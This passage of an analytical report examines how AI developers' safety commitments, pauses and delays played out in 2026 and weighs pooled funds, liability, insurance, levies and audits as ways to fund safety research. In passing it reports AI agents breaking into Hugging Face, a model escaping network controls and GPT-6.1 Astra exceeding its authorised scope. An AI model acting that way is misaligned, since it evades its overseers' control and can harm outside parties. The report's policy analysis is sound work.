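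- judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less. This is a fair argument about misuse, since a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can use the rival's model, but a poor one about accidents, because a second AI system that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from the first. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and accidents.

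Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The online forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework more broadly, arguing that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is easy to keep if the rival has almost none. If every developer adopted the same clause, standards could settle just above those of the most careless company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far.

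Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay its models in some situations, which depend on its competitors.

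| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
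| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment lapses when rivals catch up, which is when a delay would most harm Anthropic's competitive position. The second applies only if every competitor meets the standard. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when its rivals are close behind and careless, although race models suggest that this is when safety is most likely to suffer.

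Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also cited the limits of its tests, which often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, making it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also thought some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for one company to achieve.

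Anthropic conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals pressed on, and said it had been able to adopt the safeguards required so far at reasonable cost. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it had become very expensive. Zvi reported in the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all developers' safety promises worthless. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it changed the policy openly, and that a promise it expected to break would have protected nobody. But a policy that a company can rewrite when circumstances change is weak evidence of what it will do under pressure. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

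### The costly decisions of 2026

Companies' conduct in 2026 was in some ways more cautious than their promises. The table lists the main decisions.

| Date | Decision | Safety concern | Known cost | What rivals were doing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Catastrophic misuse | Part of a lead of several months | OpenAI later limited a cyber security model | Before any public incident |
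| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training | AI agents attacking outsiders | Two weeks of one kind of training, and delays to other research | Anthropic launched Opus 5 in late July | After public harm |
| August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training and moves engineers | The same | Several weeks, and about 150 product engineers | OpenAI was also pausing | After public harm |
| By mid-September | Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security | Undisclosed | OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models again | After the July incidents |
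| September | OpenAI halts training of its strongest models | A model got past network controls | 11 days | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | After the escape |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | A planned October release | Google launched four Gemini 4 models | Before release |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | Theft and misalignment | At least six weeks | Google had just finished those launches | No incident prompted it |

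Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best example of restraint before an accident. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's sceptical blog post. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* suggests that companies held back such models to avoid being held responsible for a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic was protecting itself as well as the public. It also accepted a delay that could hurt it competitively in the same month that it dropped its promise to do so, so it may have objected more to the binding commitment than to caution itself.

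### What changed after July

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, more than a thousand employees of leading developers, including senior executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

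The letter didn't commit either company to slow down. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought even a pause button would be "a wholly inadequate response" to an industry trying to make everyone obsolete. He thought its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. Still, it was unusual for so many people to ask for a way to restrain their own employers.

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. The company had also stopped research jobs in which models could run code or use the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

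OpenAI also took on a continuing cost, a clear case of an alignment tax. Its new system for monitoring AI agents uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents themselves, so an agent job that needs $10 million of computing needs about $2 million more for monitoring. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools.

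OpenAI acted both because of the break-in and because early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cyber attacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company denied it was responding solely to the break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, saying that work would stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new standard. The pause was fairly short for the most valuable work. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and AFP reported that it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

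Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security. That was about 3% of its staff, if thezvi is right that it employed about 5,300 people at the end of September. This share understates what Anthropic gave up if the engineers would otherwise have built features that customers wanted. Anthropic took these measures while it was losing ground to OpenAI.

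Much less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He seems to be arguing that companies can decide for themselves when to wait. Meta's Muse agent still did well in the App Store that month, so waiting evidently didn't ruin its chances. Meta's advertising income also makes a late model easier to afford.

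### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough (Amodei, 2026). He said the whole industry also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He said researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had, and might greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two. On this view safety funding achieves more when researchers have more time, so a developer that funds safety research without slowing its capabilities work may waste part of what it spends.

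Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

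Anthropic took only the first step on its own. It made the limits on speed depend on other companies and governments, much as it had in its February policy. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which shows he thought a company that slowed down alone would lose that advantage.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The same article reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither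 Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

Altman's promise supports what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company's good practice puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. Amodei describes one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. Safety practices can therefore help a company hire even if customers ignore them. However, recruits may exaggerate how much safety influenced their choice because they know Anthropic values it.

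Developers may find it easier to announce a commitment to outside evaluation than to keep it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wrote in December that developers were letting evaluators in but withholding some of what employees could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with partial access can still find problems, but the developer keeps some control over which problems they find.

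Some people rejected a slowdown altogether. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). After Amodei's sequel, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected instead that Amodei had thought hard about how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would keep newcomers out.

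Others agreed that AI should slow down but didn't trust Anthropic to lead the effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. The leading company has an obvious interest in a limit that keeps every company in its current position. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

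Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. This didn't break any promise, because Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. But it shows that the essay required little sacrifice from Anthropic at first. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its core plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to rivals if the plan failed. Anthropic was therefore asking for limits on work it believed its business depended on. It would have been hard for Anthropic to accept strict limits alone without telling investors that it expected to lose.

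### OpenAI and Google in the autumn

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got past network controls and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This halt was shorter than the one in the summer but covered more of the company's most important work.

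OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it was holding the model back, and admitted that its new requirements slowed releases. Thezvi was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra, and if OpenAI can soon sell an improved version, holding this one back will have cost it a few months of sales.

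Google did not obviously slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last on the day OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI held back a model while a strong rival was releasing several. The underfunding view predicts that companies will avoid this kind of sacrifice.

Google's launches are also relevant to a disagreement about what happens when one company slows down alone. Anthropic assumed in its February policy that the others would keep going. Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, argued in July that each developer has "a unilateral slowdown button that slows down all the other labs". He may have meant that when the leader slows down, rivals feel less pressure and have less new work to copy. Google's autumn launches fit Anthropic's assumption better, but they aren't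 conclusive, because Google may have planned them long before and might have moved even faster if OpenAI had kept up the pressure.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that training of Anthropic's next model would start in January instead of November, partly so that the company could better protect the model against theft. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. No incident prompted the training delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

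Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training it, though safety research could start immediately.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait for each generation of AI almost laughable. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85. If AI went through six more generations before reaching a critical level, the waits would add only 84 days. They would take up a larger share of the time if AI began to build each generation within weeks, as Amodei fears.

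Tech Trenches raised the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original start date, and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough and what counts as safety research during the 14 days. The blog accepted that the company probably did delay something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Investors could therefore have known about much of the delay before 30 November, so the rise in Anthropic's shares that day is even weaker evidence that they welcomed it.

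Anthropic had also released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a future model while the company sold new ones. This may be the most sensible way to slow down, since a company needs income to pay for safety work, but it also postpones most of the cost of slowing down.

### Self-interest or exposure?

The companies may have shown restraint because it served their long-run interest. Their choices fit this explanation well. Few businesses would buy an AI agent that exceeds its authority, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have saved OpenAI from selling a bad product. A thief who copied Anthropic's next model would get billions of dollars' worth of work for almost nothing. For example, if the six-week delay cost Anthropic $840 million, or 5% of its third-quarter revenue, it would pay for itself by lowering the chance of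 a $50 billion theft by 1.7 percentage points.

On the other reading, companies acted only after the public found out what their AI had done, and only while they could afford to. The timing partly supports this. Before July, OpenAI left some training runs that used tools unmonitored, although it could have monitored them all. Anthropic found break-ins by its own AI only because those by OpenAI's had prompted it to look. Most of the halts lasted days or weeks and were at companies with fast-growing sales or a lot of cash.

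Anthropic held back Mythos months before the public incidents, so it is too strong to say that companies showed restraint only after exposure. More likely, the incidents changed what companies thought was in their interest. A developer that had put the yearly chance of a serious break-in at 1% might have raised it to 10% after one happened, and a safeguard that had seemed too expensive would then seem worth the money. Self-interest can produce restraint this way, but it works best for dangers that have already appeared on a small scale and offers little protection against a disaster that comes without such a warning.

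It is harder to judge whether companies act safely only while they can afford to, because no company has yet had to choose between safety and serious commercial trouble. OpenAI's monitoring costs and its continued refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that some restraint continued after the worst publicity had passed. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected that keeping it would eventually cost too much, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary measures would survive a closer race.

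Companies also choose which decisions to disclose, and they have an incentive to announce a delay but not to reveal that they rejected a safety team's request for one. If executives had considered seven delays and approved them all, outsiders would see much the same record as if they had considered 70 and approved seven. A company can present an ordinary engineering delay as caution. Most of these decisions also came within five months of the same break-ins, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven independent ones.

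Evaluators with real access could improve the record by logging every request to delay a model, including those that executives refused. Even without them, outsiders will learn something in January, when Anthropic decides whether to extend its delay. It has said it will if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then, but Google's newest models will already be on sale.

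## Pooled funds, liability, insurance and mandates as ways to change the incentive

The pauses and delays of 2026 were voluntary, so each company could end its own when it became too expensive. Governments, insurers and developers could give companies stronger financial reasons to fund safety research. A pooled fund lowers the cost of research to each company. Liability for accidents raises the amount a company saves by preventing them. Insurance turns a possible future loss into an annual premium, which a safer company may be able to reduce. A spending mandate makes a company pay for research whether or not it would benefit.

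### How nuclear operators made cooperation pay

Pooling funds makes research cheaper for each member but doesn't end free-riding. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund have no known penalty for a developer that leaves or gives very little.

The American nuclear industry made it expensive for operators to stay out of its shared safety body. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the backlash from the public and regulators damaged the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how operators realised they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, conducts research, collects good practice and gives operators report cards.

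INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but operators also have financial and legal reasons to cooperate. They must belong to INPO to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can also revoke an operator's licence. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

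AI developers could make insurance conditional on funding safety research. For example, they could form a mutual insurer that required each member to pay $4 million a year for shared research. If the insurance was worth $15 million a year more to a developer than its premium, staying out would save the developer $4 million but forgo that $15 million, leaving it $11 million a year worse off.

The main objection is that nuclear operators were easier to organise. Regulation limited competition between them, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and could use a shared body to keep newcomers out. Competition law also limits the penalties that rivals may impose on one another. Supporters can reply that a government could permit cooperation on safety alone and leave the final penalties to its own regulator.

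A shared financial interest was apparently not enough to make American nuclear operators act until they had seen a disaster. A 1975 change in the law required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, with payment due only after the accident. Operators didn't set up their mutual or an effective system of inspection until after Three Mile Island.

### Testing Responsible Care against non-members

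The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no fixed targets for pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

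King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution:

1. They collected government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals.
2. For each year and branch of the industry, they calculated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than this counted as dirtier than expected.
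3. They combined the facilities' scores into a score for each company, then compared how fast members and non-members improved after 1990.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis controlled for lasting differences between companies and found no significant effect, but it relied only on the fairly few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster.

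The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress even if Responsible Care had not caused it. The study is limited because it measured emissions rather than accidents, and because members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies did.

King and Lenox thought some companies had joined Responsible Care for the reputation without doing what it required. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this and free-riding as general dangers for such schemes. Outsiders didn't check Responsible Care's members, whereas INPO had inspections, a link to insurance and a regulator that could close plants. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The evidence for INPO's success also comes mainly from case studies,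 with no comparison like King and Lenox's.

The chemical industry later added some of what was missing. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and check impartially whether they comply. A pooled research fund for AI would probably need both outside pressure and impartial checks to get more than token contributions.

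### Making developers pay for the largest harms

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its assets or a thousand times. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it would refuse to spend $20 million on research that eliminated the danger. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

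The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to charge developers for catastrophes they had risked but not caused. Courts could do this when a model caused a smaller harm in a way that revealed the larger danger.

For example, suppose the same model has a 20% chance of first causing a minor incident, in which it takes over a customer's servers and does $5 million of damage. The court would award the customer $5 million, then add punitive damages for the catastrophe. The developer is ignoring $990 million of expected harm, and the court would have only a one in five chance of charging for it. The punitive award should therefore be about $5 billion:

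$990 million ÷ 0.2 = $4.95 billion

The developer could afford this, so the threat of having to pay it would make the $20 million research programme a bargain. Smaller companies couldn't pay, which is one reason Weil also wants insurance to cover damages once a company has used up its assets.

Courts would struggle to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the judge put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, the punitive award in the example would fall from $5 billion to about $5 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are about 1,000 times. A defender of the proposal can answer that courts now treat these risks as costing nothing, which is surely further from the truth than a rough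 estimate. But the proposal can't deter a developer whose model gives no warning before the catastrophe.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* questions whether limited assets are the main problem. It says Google or Microsoft could easily pay a liability of $20 billion, which is roughly the most that insurers will cover for any company. In 2025 it said Anthropic might not be able to, but Anthropic now has more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments. The article also suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in reserve, because the race for customers matters more to them. This is only an intuition, but it fits the race models. However, no developer could pay in full for damage in the trillions of dollars.

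The liability rule also affects a developer's incentive to fund research. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with the best practice in its industry. A developer that already meets this standard gains little from research that would raise it, and may be worse off if the research succeeds. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so any research that prevents harm can save it money.

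### When insurers make companies safer

An insurer can give a company a reason to act before anything goes wrong. According to one article, insurers said they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for cover against AI catastrophes. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If safety research moved a developer from the top of that range to the bottom, it would save $12 million a year. That saving would be certain, unlike the benefit of avoiding an accident that might never happen.

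Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving the customer to pay part of each loss, inspecting its operations and refusing to cover bad risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when these efforts are likely to outweigh the carelessness:

| Condition | Why it helps | Position in AI |
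|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Only a few companies build the most advanced models |
| Cover for catastrophes | The insurer can't afford to wait for accidents and learn from them | Policies mostly exclude or limit it |
| A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual | It knows the industry, and a mutual's owners gain from fewer losses | Specialists cover small and medium accidents |
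| Little competition between insurers | The insurer keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research | Several insurers compete for ordinary AI risks |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm becomes cheaper than fighting lawsuits | Courts have decided few relevant cases |

Insurance has a mixed record of reducing harm in other industries. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did. In one study, drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although they were already safer than average. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as major oil spills, but sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent releases. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who hid damaging information, which reduced the clients' liability and made further harm more likely. The Three Mile Island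 accident happened even though the operator had liability insurance from a specialist insurer.

Insurers also have more trouble reducing harm from crime, because criminals change their methods. They are therefore more likely to pay for research on accidental failures than on deliberate misuse. The article's author works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company didn't fund the research.

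### What insurers will cover

At the end of 2025, existing insurance policies probably covered most of the losses AI had caused, such as losses from chatbots' false statements. They almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limited the payout for any single mistake, however many people it hurt. More insurers were starting to exclude AI risks altogether, so cover for ordinary losses could shrink too.

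The largest individual policies for accidents and liability are worth a few billion dollars. A company with several might have up to $20 billion of coverage, which would cover 40% of the damage from a $50 billion accident. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News.

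The article therefore proposes that governments require insurance, and shows that the effect depends heavily on how the law is written. If a law made thousands of companies buy $100 million of cover for AI accidents in general, insurers would give each customer little attention and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The biggest developers would avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent company.

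The article's preferred law would apply only to the few most advanced developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer other than its own captive. Insurers probably wouldn't offer this much voluntarily, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Developers in a mutual would own the insurer, so they would share the savings from any research it funded.

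Insurers have priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well without past examples, knowing what might go wrong but not how often. They did much worse with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic, which they hadn't foreseen. The article suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new dangers.

An insurer that covers losses up to $2 billion also has no more reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than a $2 billion one. It would still fund some research that prevented both, but it wouldn't pay for completely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' current products. Safety by design, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, would therefore need another source of money.

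### Required spending and levies

A government could require each developer to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on major technology companies to voluntarily devote at least a third, and a law could set the same figure. Because the law would apply to every developer in the country, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it.

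A mandatory minimum would change spending only if it were higher than what companies already spend. If Anthropic's 6% of research computing in one July week was typical, a 5% rule wouldn't affect the company. Tsoy found the same problem with minimum safety levels, which change nothing if companies would exceed them anyway.

A high minimum for safety spending would tempt companies to change what they count as safety research instead of changing the research they do. A developer might satisfy a 15% rule by counting projects that also improve capability, without reassigning anyone. A strict definition and an outside auditor would make this harder, but a spending rule can't ensure that the research is good.

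A levy would take money from developers and let an independent body choose which research to fund. Every developer would have to pay, which would deal with free-riding, and the body's independence would address many of the critics' worries about corporate influence. A levy of 0.5% on Anthropic's annual revenue would raise about $175 million, nearly five times the value of the Alignment Project.

A developer might respond to the levy by cutting its own safety research by the same amount. But it would probably keep the research that improves its products, since that would still make money. The independent body could concentrate on subjects the company had no reason to fund, so a levy could improve the mix of research even if total spending rose by less than the sum collected. A developer might also threaten to move abroad. The government could reduce this risk by charging the levy on sales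 to customers in the country, wherever the developer was based.

A flat levy doesn't reward caution. The United States funds compensation for oil spills with a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless oil companies pay the same rate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The lack of reward for caution matters less if the levy is mainly meant to pay for research. A government could both reward caution and fund research by charging developers according to the danger their models pose, and the article suggests charging this way for disasters that private insurers won't cover. The government would then have to estimate those dangers, which is as hard for officials as for judges.

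The money should probably fund specific research projects rather than general computing subsidies, which Jensen and colleagues found could make a disaster more likely.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

An audit changes the incentive by making neglect harder to hide. Illinois adopted this approach in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies' own reports to outside verification.

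According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and update it every year. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and report serious safety incidents. The summary doesn't mention a duty to fund research, but the law may increase research spending indirectly, since a developer needs reliable tests to assess catastrophic risks and has to show an auditor what it did.

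Each developer writes its own framework, much as chemical companies set their own targets under Responsible Care. A developer could therefore pass an audit by keeping modest promises. The developer also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The law's rules on auditors' access and on publishing results should help, because outsiders can compare developers and notice a weak framework or a suspiciously lenient audit.

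Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a commitment to fund research. According to NDTV Profit, the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

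If the companies keep their word, the accord will have the outside checks that Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. But it has no compulsory link between inspection and insurance, as the nuclear industry does, and no equivalent of a regulator that can close a plant. A company could dismiss its auditor and lose only some goodwill. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028 for the signatories it counts as large developers, whatever happens to the accord.
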